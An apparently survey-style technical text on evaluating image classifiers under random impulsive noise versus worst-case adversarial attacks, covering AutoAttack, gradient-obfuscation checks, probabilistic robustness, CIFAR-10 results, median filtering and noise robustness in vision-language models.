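To estimate noisy accuracy, N, the evaluator makes one noisy copy of each of the n = 10,000 test images and calculates the fraction that the classifier labels correctly. If the test images are themselves a random sample, the standard error of this estimate is √(N(1 − N)/n). At N = 95%, this is 0.22 percentage points, so the estimate will be within about 0.43 points of the true value 95% of the time.

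Using more noisy copies of each image reduces only the part of the standard error that comes from the noise. With ten copies per image, the standard error falls to 0.07 points for classifier B but stays at 0.22 points for classifier A, because all of A's uncertainty comes from which images are in the test set.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand samples often suffice to estimate an average, while the exact worst case is usually intractable to compute. Robust accuracy depends on the worst case, so an evaluator has to search for errors with attacks. If an attack finds an error, the classifier is not robust on that image, but if it finds none, either there is none or the attack was too weak. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, apart from the sampling error of the test set.

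A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters the label a classifier gives it. The share of test images that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where possible, but noted in 2019 that most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them. A certificate covers only one image and the allowed changes to it, so it proves nothing about images outside the test set.

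Together, the two bounds give a range that contains the true robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example for the MNIST handwritten digits with an L∞ limit of 0.3. One network had a reported robust accuracy of 96.38% under attack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Stronger attacks reduced the upper bound to 93.96%, which leaves a range of 0.64 percentage points. Such a narrow range is unusual, and this network had been trained specifically for certification.

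### AutoAttack

The attacks that produced the 93.96% are part of AutoAttack, a standard test by Croce and Hein for L∞ and L2 limits. Evaluators had often relied on projected gradient descent with a poorly chosen step size or loss, and so overestimated robustness. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, where ε is the size limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continues from the best image so far.
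- Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, also run against nine wrong classes, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The new loss solves a numerical problem. If a classifier gives the true class a softmax score extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Anyone can cause this by multiplying all raw scores by 1,000, which changes no label. For a correctly labelled image, the basic version of the new loss is

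−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest raw scores. With scores of 10, 7 and 4, it equals −3/6 = −0.5. With scores of 10,000, 7,000 and 4,000, it is still −0.5, so the attack works as before.

The choice of loss in an attack can greatly change the measured robust accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 89.48% with cross-entropy and to 0.00% with the new loss. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have wrongly concluded that the network was highly robust.

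AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The resulting robust accuracy can be lower than under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, accuracy under the individual attacks was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, but only 18.50% of the images were robust to all four.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Most robust accuracies from before 2020 are therefore doubtful unless someone has measured them again. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and its result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The version they describe uses L∞ and L2 limits,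 so it does not directly measure robustness to impulsive noise or sparse attacks.

### Random noise as a check on the attack

The inequality between the two measures gives evaluators a way to detect faulty attacks. If a model has a robust accuracy of 60% under a gradient attack but an accuracy of 50% under random changes within the same limit, then the 60% figure is too high, unless the gap is due to sampling error. Every random change that caused an error was also available to the attacker, so the gradient attack must have missed some errors.

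The test is stricter when it compares results image by image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends sampling at least 100,000 points within the limit. If this finds an error on an image where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack is not working properly. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, and say these changes should succeed less often than a white-box attack.

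A defence usually fails the check because it has damaged the gradients instead of removing the errors. It may contain a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative, or add randomness that makes each gradient unreliable. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences published at a major conference in 2018, found that seven relied on such effects, and circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

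The paper lists four other warning signs: a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, an attack with no size limit fails on some images, or raising the limit does not make the attack more successful. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) shows how researchers use the list. It reports an accuracy of 76.81% after one step of projected gradient descent and 44.83% after 40 steps. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 64/255 lowered accuracy to 8.12%, and testing 100,000 random points found no errors where the attack had failed. These results are what one would expect from a sound attack.

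An evaluation can pass these checks and still be unsound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the five warning signs, although damaged gradients are the main source of its apparent robustness. The random check gives especially weak reassurance. If 100,000 independent draws cause no error on an image, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate on that image is below about 3 in 100,000. The flat-boundary formula for Gaussian noise shows that an error can lie close to the image even when the error rate is far lower than that.

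The comparison also requires noise drawn without feedback from the model. Square Attack makes random changes too, but it uses feedback to select among them. It left lower accuracy than the other three attacks on eight of Croce and Hein's nine MNIST models, and on the ninth it and another attack both reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack that beats a white-box attack as strong evidence of damaged gradients. Such a result shows at least that the gradient attack was not the strongest available, but it is less worrying for an optimised search to beat that attack by a few points than for noise drawn without feedback to beat it by any margin.

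The most important condition for impulsive noise is that the random changes and the attack have the same limit. A classifier can have a robust accuracy of 45% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 30% on noisy images at p = 0.2 without the evaluation being faulty, because the noise makes changes that the attacker was not allowed to make. A check with impulsive noise is valid only if the attacker is allowed to replace at least as many entries as the noise does.

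### Correct on almost every draw

Some measures lie between the average and the worst case. The best known is probabilistic robustness, which accepts an image if the classifier is right on all but a small share ρ of noisy copies. Robey and colleagues define the accuracy as

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of test images with qᵢ ≥ 1 − ρ.

Robust accuracy separates classifiers A and B, but the tolerance ρ can reverse their ranking. At ρ = 0.01, A scores 95% and B scores 0%, because there is no image that B classifies correctly at least 99% of the time. At ρ = 0.05, A still scores 95%, but B scores 100%.

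Noisy accuracy, N, gives a limited guarantee about robust accuracy. Each image that fails the condition is misclassified on more than a fraction ρ of its draws, so the share of failing images is at most (1 − N)/ρ. With a noisy accuracy of 99.9%, at least 98% of images must be classified correctly on at least 95% of draws. With a noisy accuracy of 95% and ρ = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, as classifier B shows.

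*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Webb and colleagues (2019) with one of the earliest estimators of an image's probabilistic robustness. Robey and colleagues developed a training method for probabilistic robustness. They trace the idea to older methods in operations research and control theory that allow a constraint to fail with a small probability. Their results for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network range from the average case to the worst case, all with changes of at most 8/255.

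| Condition | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Correct without noise | 94.38% |
| Correct on one random draw, on average | 91.31% |
| Correct on at least 90% of draws | 86.35% |
| Correct on at least 95% of draws | 84.20% |
| Correct on at least 99% of draws | 79.17% |
| Correct after projected gradient descent | 1.25% |

This network's errors under noise are concentrated in a minority of the images, so it is more like A than B. But the table does not determine how many images it would classify correctly across repeated draws. An image with q = 0.99 has a 37% chance of being classified correctly in each of 100 draws, while one with q = 1 is always classified correctly. Taken at face value, the figures imply that between 29% and 81% of the images would be classified correctly in all 100 draws. The drop from 79.17% to 1.25% is by far the largest step in the table.

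That last step is so large because of high-dimensional geometry. When an image has 3,072 entries, the decision boundary is flat and random changes are drawn from a ball with an L2 radius of 0.5, the image must be only about 0.021 from the boundary for the classifier to be right on 99% of draws. The distance rises to about 0.043 for it to be right on all but one draw in a million, and must exceed 0.5 for it to be right for every change. Even allowing only one error in a million draws is therefore much closer to the average case than to the worst case.

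Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with Gaussian distributions. For any fixed ρ above zero, the error rate of the best linear classifier for probabilistic robustness approaches the best possible clean error rate as the dimension d grows, with a gap of order 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the gap does not vanish. They present this as an advantage, since a classifier can satisfy the condition with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it may also mean that the condition is very weak. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained for this measure, classified at least 99% of draws correctly for 88.55% of images, but it classified only 0.71% of images correctly after projected gradient descent.

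Their training method uses another intermediate measure, the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of draws. If nine of ten draws have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 3, the average loss is 0.39, the worst is 3, and the conditional value at risk for ρ = 20% is 1.55. Small improvements on the worst draws lower this measure even when the number of errors stays the same, so training can reduce it step by step.

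*PRBench* is a benchmark for probabilistic robustness with 229 trained models on seven image datasets. Its ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 89.82% at ρ = 0.01 and a radius of 0.03, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. The probabilistic robustness figures are not directly comparable with those of Robey and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues, who built *PRBench*, count only images that the classifier labels correctly without noise. Multiplying 89.82% by the network's clean accuracy of 94.85% gives about 85% of all test images, compared with 79.17% in the earlier study. The remaining difference may come from the training or the sampling.

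Zhang and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, and Robey and colleagues used uniform noise. Neither study covers impulsive noise, but the definition applies to it unchanged. An evaluator would add random salt-and-pepper noise at a stated density to many copies of each image and record the share of copies that the classifier labels correctly.

### Accidents and opponents

Noisy accuracy is the practical measure when damage is accidental. If a camera sends 10,000 noisy images a day, a classifier with a noisy accuracy of 95% will mislabel about 500 of them. Extremely rare patterns of noise have almost no effect on this number. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the noise model matches the camera's actual noise.

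Taking several pictures with random noise can even favour the classifier that is weaker against an opponent. Suppose the camera takes three pictures of each object, with fresh noise in each, and the system accepts the majority label. Classifier B is right on at least two of the three pictures 99.3% of the time. Classifier A stays at 95% because it makes the same errors on all three. B is therefore the better choice for this camera, although it is far worse than A against someone who can try 100 noisy copies. B loses its advantage if a defect affects the same pixels in all three pictures.

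Average accuracy hardly matters when someone is trying to fool the classifier. A person who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs only one version that works, and will not submit the others. Carlini and colleagues give two more reasons to measure the worst case. Worst-case tests can expose failures too rare for random tests to find, although a good result gives assurance only about changes within the tested limit. They also show how far classifiers still are from human vision, since people rarely change their answer after such small changes.

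The main objection to robust accuracy is that training for it lowers accuracy on clean images. Robey and colleagues argue that training against every allowed change makes this sacrifice for the sake of very rare events. Carlini and colleagues accept that if attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be too much. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* adds that speech recognition researchers pay more attention to street noise and similar disturbances than to adversarial audio, because such disturbances are always present. These are good reasons to prefer an average when no one is trying to cause errors, but the average still does not measure security.

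The right measure depends on what the opponent can do, and many opponents fall between a faulty sensor and a white-box attacker. If the opponent can upload only one noisy image, the right measure is accuracy on noisy images. If they can submit 100 noisy copies, it is the survival rate after 100 draws. If they can see the model's scores and choose which pixels to change, the evaluator needs to test with a sparse attack that has a realistic limit on the number of changed pixels.

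## Results on CIFAR-10 under impulsive noise

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center varied the number of noisy images used to train a CIFAR-10 network. The accuracy of an ordinary network can fall from about 93% on clean images to about 25% under impulsive noise with a density of 0.2. Adding the same noise to a tenth of the training images restores nearly all of the lost accuracy.

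### Training with and without noisy images

The network was an 18-layer ResNet with random starting weights. It was trained on 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the other 5,000 were used to choose the best version. After 100 passes through the training images, its accuracy on clean images was 92.89%. Another 100 passes raised this only to 94.22%, so the noise experiments used 100 passes.

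The researchers tested noise densities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At each density, they corrupted 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They trained ten networks for each setting and measured their accuracy on the clean test set and on a copy with noise of the same density added to every image.

Networks trained only on clean images did poorly on noisy ones, with an accuracy of about 25% at p = 0.2. When 10% to 20% of the training images (4,500 to 9,000) contained noise, accuracy on the noisy test set rose to about 91% at all three densities. Adding noise to just 5% of the images brought most of the improvement, and going beyond 10% added little. Training with noise lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, to around 92% at p = 0.05 and about 91% at p = 0.2.

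Since training brought accuracy back to 91%, the noise cannot have caused the failure by destroying the information needed to recognise the objects. Even at p = 0.2, four fifths of the entries keep their exact values, and the noise rarely replaces every value in a neighbourhood. In a 3 × 3 window, the chance that it replaces all nine values of a given colour is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

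The networks trained on clean images also failed far more often than the linear calculation predicts, making errors on about 75% of images. For an image 0.2 from a flat boundary, the calculation predicts that noise at p = 0.2 causes an error in about 22% of draws, or up to 33% if it replaces whole pixels. With a single flat boundary, noise centred on the image cannot cause errors in more than half of the draws, however close the boundary is. Competition among ten classes can raise that limit, but an error rate of 75% suggests that the noise also shifts images systematically in a harmful direction. The loss of contrast and the accumulated responses of the first filters could both cause such a shift.

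Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues describe the noisy training images as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. But a regulariser would normally also improve accuracy on new clean images, and here clean accuracy fell slightly. The simpler explanation is that the networks were trained on the kind of image used in the test.

The same study tested Gaussian noise and blur. At the strongest setting of each corruption, networks tested on the corruption they were trained with were most accurate for salt-and-pepper noise. The strongest blur reduced the accuracy of networks trained on clean images to about 20%, and training with blurred images raised it to somewhat above 80%. The ranking of the three corruptions depends on the chosen strengths, which the researchers based partly on earlier papers and partly on how degraded the images looked. Their strongest Gaussian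 noise, with standard deviation 0.5, has an L2 norm of about 28 before clipping, roughly twice that of salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.2. They report that preliminary experiments at p = 0.4 followed the same pattern.

Every noisy test used the same type and density of noise as the training, so the 91% applies when both are known in advance. A network trained at p = 0.05 may do much worse at p = 0.2, but the study includes no figures for such a mismatch. The researchers also ran no adversarial attack, so the 91% is a noisy accuracy, and the robust accuracy of these networks is unknown.

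### A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer at 10% noise

Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, tested two larger networks with salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.10. Both networks were already trained, and they fine-tuned them by continuing the training on CIFAR-10 images. They used 15,000 images for the ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and 25.6 million weights. The other network, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer with 85.8 million weights, first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. It reached a higher clean accuracy than the ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Athreya and Rosen do not report adding noise to either network's training images.

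Impulsive noise reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 89.5% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing, and the vision transformer's from 96.0% to 62.0%. The noise tests used only 200 images, 20 from each class, so sampling error alone gives the 62.0% a margin of about ±7 percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank models with similar accuracy, but the transformer's 34-point drop and the 52-point gap between the two networks under noise are much larger.

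Salt-and-pepper noise reduced the transformer's accuracy the most. Under each of the four other kinds of noise tested, the transformer kept at least 89.5% accuracy. The ResNet-50 was less accurate under every kind of noise. It reached 76.0% under uniform noise and 63.0% under Gaussian noise, and fell to 10.0% under both shot noise and salt-and-pepper noise.

Athreya and Rosen call the transformer's loss disproportionate because the noise affects only 10% of the pixels, but this leaves out how much each affected value changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.10 has an L2 norm of about √(307/3) ≈ 10.1, while their Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a norm of about 5.5. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.18 to have the same norm as the salt-and-pepper noise. Part of the difference between 91.5% accuracy under Gaussian noise and 62.0%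 under salt-and-pepper noise may therefore come from the larger norm of the salt-and-pepper noise.

They mainly wanted to examine how the noise changes a network's internal representation of the images. They recorded the outputs of the transformer's last encoder layer for the 200 test images, which represent each image as a point in a 768-dimensional space. They then linked every pair of points closer than some threshold and raised the threshold step by step. Linked points form clusters, which merge as the threshold grows. If the network separates the classes well, points from the same class link at much lower thresholds than points from different classes.

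On clean images, the ten classes formed compact clusters that stayed separate over several thresholds. Under Gaussian noise, the clusters merged earlier, and pairs such as cat and dog began to overlap. Under salt-and-pepper noise, most classes had already merged into a single cluster by the second stage of the diagram. The noise therefore damages the features used for the final decision, and a small adjustment to the last step of the network would probably not repair them.

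Neither result shows whether vision transformers resist impulsive noise better than convolutional networks, because the two networks also differed in earlier training, size and the number of CIFAR-10 images they saw. The ResNet-50 did worse at a noise density of p = 0.10 than the ResNet-18 of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did at p = 0.20, so results for one residual network may not hold for another.

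### CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, lets researchers avoid such differences between tests by using the same damaged copies of all 10,000 test images. Each type of damage comes in five severities. The 15 main types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise.

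Many papers report only the average over all corruption types and severities, which is not enough to judge robustness to impulse noise. Impulse noise makes up one fifteenth of that average, so a network's accuracy on it could fall by 30 percentage points while the average fell by only two.

On CIFAR-10-C, Athreya and Rosen tested one corruption from each group and chose Gaussian noise rather than impulse noise for the noise group. At the strongest severity, the transformer's accuracy fell to 68.3% under Gaussian noise, 75.8% under fog, 80.0% under compression and 81.8% under motion blur. These results do not show how it would do under impulse noise.

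The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are also milder than those in ImageNet-C, the version for larger photographs. Cohen and Gilmore list the impulse-noise densities of ImageNet-C as 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.17 and 0.27. For CIFAR-10-C, they give values only for Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation runs from 0.04 to 0.10, compared with 0.08 to 0.38 in ImageNet-C. If the impulse densities are smaller in the same proportion, they run from roughly 0.015 to 0.07. By this rough estimate, even the strongest impulse noise in CIFAR-10-C would be weaker than the 10% noise in Athreya and Rosen's test.

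Cohen and Gilmore provide separate impulse-noise results for a 40-layer wide residual network (a ResNet with more filters in each layer) with 2.33 million weights. They trained it for 400 passes through the training data with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image. The alterations affect the whole image and include no pixel noise, so the network was not trained on impulse noise. Its accuracy was 91.0% on clean images and averaged 76.3% on the official CIFAR-10-C impulse-noise images over the five severities.

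The network did slightly better under impulse noise than under the other kinds. It averaged 75.5% under speckle noise, 74.5% under shot noise and 68.8% under Gaussian noise. In the tests by Athreya and Rosen, salt-and-pepper noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. The two findings are compatible because the ranking depends on how strong each kind of noise is.

Interpolated ResNets, a 2020 design intermediate between residual and ordinary networks, reached 67.95% on impulse noise. Cohen and Gilmore's plain network scored about eight points higher, but differences in training such as AugMix may account for much of that gap.

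### Damping isolated values inside the network

Cohen and Gilmore also tested a change to the network itself, which they call lateral inhibition. It adapts a rule from Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The rule is fixed, so training cannot alter it, and it works in four steps:

1. The layer computes its output as usual, and the method rescales each value to z, between 0 and 1.
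2. For each position, the method averages the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input. The average m also lies between 0 and 1.
3. It computes two numbers from m. The "birth" value B is highest when m is near 5/8, and the "survival" value S is highest when m is near 3/8.
4. It replaces z with ((1 − z)B + zS) / ((1 − z)² + z²).

A value near 0 therefore follows the birth rule, and a value near 1 follows the survival rule. For example, if z is 0.9 and the neighbourhood average is 3/8, S is about 0.52 and B about 0.06, and the new value is about 0.57. If the average is only 0.05, S drops to about 0.02 and B is practically zero, so the new value is about 0.02. A strong response thus survives in a moderately active neighbourhood but is almost erased when it stands alone. Salt-and-pepper noise tends to produce such isolated responses in a layer that detects fine detail.

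On CIFAR-10, accuracy under impulse noise rose modestly, from 76.3% to 79.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.8%. The 2.9-point gain under impulse noise was smaller than the gains under the three other kinds of noise, which were between 4.8 and 6.0 percentage points. Averaging the gains across all four would therefore overstate the benefit for impulse noise.

Cohen and Gilmore found a much larger effect on images of handwritten digits, where the method raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under impulse noise from 41.7% to 83.5%. They attribute the smaller gain on CIFAR-10 to where the rule is placed. In the digit network, the first rule is applied directly to the image, but in the CIFAR-10 network an ordinary convolution comes first. This convolution spreads each speck over neighbouring positions and many channels, so damaged values are no longer isolated when the rule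 is applied.

The improvement on CIFAR-10 appeared in all five pairs of networks they trained, so chance in training is unlikely to explain it. But they chose parts of the design while experimenting on CIFAR-10 and did not reserve a separate test set for the final comparison, so the three-point gain may be somewhat smaller on new data. Cohen has also applied for a patent on the method.

### Why the figures disagree

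The results for CIFAR-10 range from 10.0% to about 91%.

| Network and source | Training | Test noise | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues | Clean images only | p = 0.2 | about 93% | about 25% |
| ResNet-18, Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues | 10% to 20% of images with the test noise | p = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 | about 91% to 92% | about 91% |
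| ResNet-50, Athreya and Rosen | Fine-tuned on 15,000 images | p = 0.10 | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| ViT-B/16, Athreya and Rosen | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned on 5,000 images | p = 0.10 | 96.0% | 62.0% |
| Wide ResNet, Cohen and Gilmore | AugMix, no pixel noise | CIFAR-10-C, mean of five severities | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Wide ResNet with lateral inhibition, Cohen and Gilmore | AugMix, no pixel noise | CIFAR-10-C, mean of five severities | 91.8% | 79.2% |

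Comparisons between rows from the same study are the most reliable, because the test noise and test images usually match. Density is the most obvious difference between studies, but equal density may not mean equal noise, because replacing single entries affects more pixels than replacing whole pixels. Of the three studies, only Cohen and Gilmore make clear which they did, and they replaced single entries.

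Whether noise is added before or after resizing can matter just as much. ViT-B/16 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image must be enlarged sevenfold in each direction, and each original pixel becomes a block of 49. If noise is added first, a damaged pixel spoils its whole block. If it is added afterwards, noise at p = 0.10 damages only about a tenth of the values in each block, and the rest keep the original colour. A network that averages over small areas can then recover most of the picture.

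Athreya and Rosen's Gaussian results suggest how large this effect can be. The transformer kept an accuracy of 91.5% under Gaussian noise that they generated themselves, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its accuracy was 68.3% on the CIFAR-10-C images with the strongest Gaussian noise, although Cohen and Gilmore give the same standard deviation for those images. The benchmark adds its noise to the small images, before any enlargement. If Athreya and Rosen added theirs after enlargement, averaging over a block of 49 independent values would make the typical error seven times smaller.

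They do not state whether they added the noise before or after enlarging the images, and a different scale for the colour values could also explain part of the gap. If they also added the salt-and-pepper noise after enlargement, the transformer's 62.0% came from an easier test than 10% noise on the original images, and the ResNet-50's fall to 10.0% would be even more striking.

The table cannot show how much of the vision transformer's advantage comes from pretraining rather than from other causes. The ResNet-18 was trained only on CIFAR-10, the transformer was pretrained on a much larger dataset, and the wide ResNet was trained with AugMix. None of the three studies tested the same architecture with and without pretraining under impulsive noise.

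An average over severities hides how quickly accuracy falls as noise increases. For example, a classifier with accuracies of 88%, 84%, 79%, 70% and 60% at five severities has a mean of 76.2%, the same as a classifier that scores 76.2% at every severity. The first is much better in light noise and much worse in heavy noise. A published mean of 76% does not distinguish between them, and it cannot be compared with a result at a single noise density.

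The choice of severities also changes the average. On CIFAR-10-C, the wide ResNet with lateral inhibition has a mean accuracy of 77.8% over Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Cohen and Gilmore also tested a version of this network on CIFAR-10 images with the stronger settings of ImageNet-C, where its mean over the same three noise types was 39.1%. They trained this version for 100 passes instead of 400 and used 1,500 test images instead of 10,000, but its clean accuracy was only about one point lower, so most of the difference must come from the stronger noise. Both results are averages over "severities 1 to 5", and a reader who saw only that label could easily mistake them for results of the same test.

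### Vision-language models under salt-and-pepper noise

Recent work has extended these tests to vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about an image. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA, a family of such models. LLaVA-1.5 cuts an image of 336 × 336 pixels into 576 square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. Processing all 576 is slow, so engineers often discard most of them. The researchers examined how noise affects which tokens are kept.

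A common method keeps the tokens with the highest attention scores, which the image encoder uses to weigh the importance of each patch. Rossigneux and colleagues added mild Gaussian noise to the input and found that only 13% of the 15 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 15. The original top tokens moved by 288 places on average, about as far as in a random reordering. The model's answers changed little at first, because neighbouring patches often contain nearly the same information. Performance fell sharply when the noise grew stronger or the model kept fewer tokens.

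Salt-and-pepper noise also reaches nearly every token. Each patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 entries. If noise at p = 0.01 replaces single entries in the full-size image, a patch has no corrupted entries with probability 0.99⁵⁸⁸, or about 0.3%. On average, fewer than two of the 576 patches are clean, or about 80 if the noise replaces whole pixels. A selection method therefore cannot avoid the noise by selecting clean patches, except when the density is very low.

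Rossigneux and colleagues instead group similar tokens into clusters and keep the token with the most attention in each cluster. They then use the cluster's other tokens to reduce the noise in the one they kept. To stop badly damaged tokens from distorting the clusters, they use the Huber distance, which grows with the square of small distances but only linearly for large ones. With a changeover point of 1, a token at distance 10 counts 19 times as much as one at distance 1, compared with 100 times as much under squared distance. The method needs no retraining.

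They report consistent gains over other token selection methods on MM-Vet, a set of questions about images, under both Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. Across their tests, the advantage reached 20% in the most extreme conditions, with heavy noise and only 16 tokens left. These gains are relative to other ways of discarding tokens, so they do not measure how much accuracy a model that keeps all 576 tokens loses to noise. The tasks also require reading, reasoning and general knowledge, so their scores cannot be converted into accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

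## Whether a defence against one helps against the other

Networks trained on images with random noise can become far more accurate under impulsive noise, but they resist an attacker only slightly better than ordinary networks. Adversarial training protects against small changes chosen by an attacker, but its effect on accuracy under impulsive noise ranges from a gain of 28 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to a loss of about 41 points on handwritten digits. Filters remove random specks almost perfectly, but an attacker who takes the filter into account can get past it.

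### The median filter

A median filter replaces every value in an image with the median of the values around it. The 3 × 3 version sorts the nine values of one colour in a square of nine pixels and outputs the fifth. If eight of the values are 0.4 and a white speck has turned the ninth into 1, the fifth value is 0.4 and the speck disappears, whereas an averaging filter would leave a faint smear.

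Suppose that all nine original values are equal, as in a patch of clear sky. The filter then outputs a wrong value only if at least five of the nine turn black or at least five turn white. Black and white specks do not combine: with three of each, the middle value is still an original one. At p = 0.2, each value turns white with probability 0.1, so the chance of at least five white values is

126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + … ≈ 0.0009.

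Black is equally likely, so the output is wrong about 0.18% of the time, although the noise itself replaces 20% of the values.

| Density p | Chance of a wrong output in a flat area | Entries replaced in a CIFAR-10 image | Wrong entries after filtering, if the whole image is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002% | 154 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.007% | 307 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.18% | 614 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 1,536 | 301 |

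The median filter can change pixels at edges and in fine texture even when a real photograph has no noise. It deletes any line one pixel wide, and in a picture only 32 pixels across, a bird's leg or a ship's mast may be no wider than that. Filtering can therefore lower accuracy on clean images somewhat, especially if the network was trained on unfiltered ones.

An attacker can deliberately group five specks that random noise would put together only by chance. Five white pixels in the shape of a plus sign make the filter output white at the centre. If ten white pixels form a strip two pixels wide and five long, six of them are still white after filtering, whereas all ten would vanish if scattered singly. The filter rules out many of the patterns a sparse attack could use and probably raises the number of pixels the attack needs. But a sparse attack needs so few pixels against an ordinary network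 that it can lose some efficiency and still work.

Small changes to every entry also get through a 3×3 median filter. Suppose an attacker raises or lowers each entry of a flat patch by 0.03. All nine values in each window are then off by 0.03, and so is their median. The filter changes only the pattern of increases and decreases, because each output follows the majority in its window. This may ruin a pattern computed for the unfiltered network. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead raise or lower all the entries in a patch together, and the filter leaves that change almost intact.

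### Attackers who allow for the filter

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes attackers who can alter an image after it has been filtered from those who can alter it only beforehand. The filter offers no protection against the first group. Against the second, low-pass filters, which smooth out fine detail, greatly reduced the effect of all four attacks tested, including the fast gradient sign method. According to the paper, however, attackers can recover much of the lost effect by building the filter into their optimisation.

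Filters designed for impulsive noise have also performed well against sparse attacks on photographs of German traffic signs, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They can be used without knowledge of the attack or the network. However, an attacker may know about the filter, and high accuracy against perturbations computed for the network alone does not guarantee high accuracy against perturbations computed for the filter and the network together.

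*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports a direct test of the median filter against adversarial examples. The researchers treated the filter as part of the classifier and attacked the combination. An attacker can compute a gradient through the filter because the median of an odd number of values is always one of them. A small change to that value changes the output by the same amount, and a small change to any other value has no effect. The researchers tried windows from 1 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels on MNIST and a 2 × 2 window on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks needed no more distortion than attacks on a network without the filter, and some filters made adversarial examples easier to find.

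The experiment rules out the median filter as a general defence, but it measured distortion by L2 norm, so it does not show how many pixels a sparse attack would need to change to defeat the filter.

A median filter may fail even against attacks that don't take it into account. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes tests on Inception v4, an image classification network, with perturbations of up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The filter hardly changed the error rate of this or other ordinarily trained networks. Adversarially trained networks with the filter resisted the attacks well, but the attacks were generated using copies of the networks without the filter.

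These results seem to conflict with the success of low-pass filters in the 2021 tests. The filters were different, and the perturbations may have differed in strength too.

Filtering is still an effective defence against random noise. It restored Google Cloud Vision's labels in the 2017 study because no one had designed the noise to survive filtering.

### Training on random noise

The German Aerospace Center's networks reached 91% accuracy on noise of the same type and density as they were trained on. The evidence is mixed for other noise. Geirhos and co-authors (2018) trained ImageNet classifiers on a fixed set of corruptions and found that the classifiers were not generally robust to corruptions they had not been trained on. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) summarise the study this way in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They note that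 its training noise was far heavier than in their own experiments, which had a different outcome.

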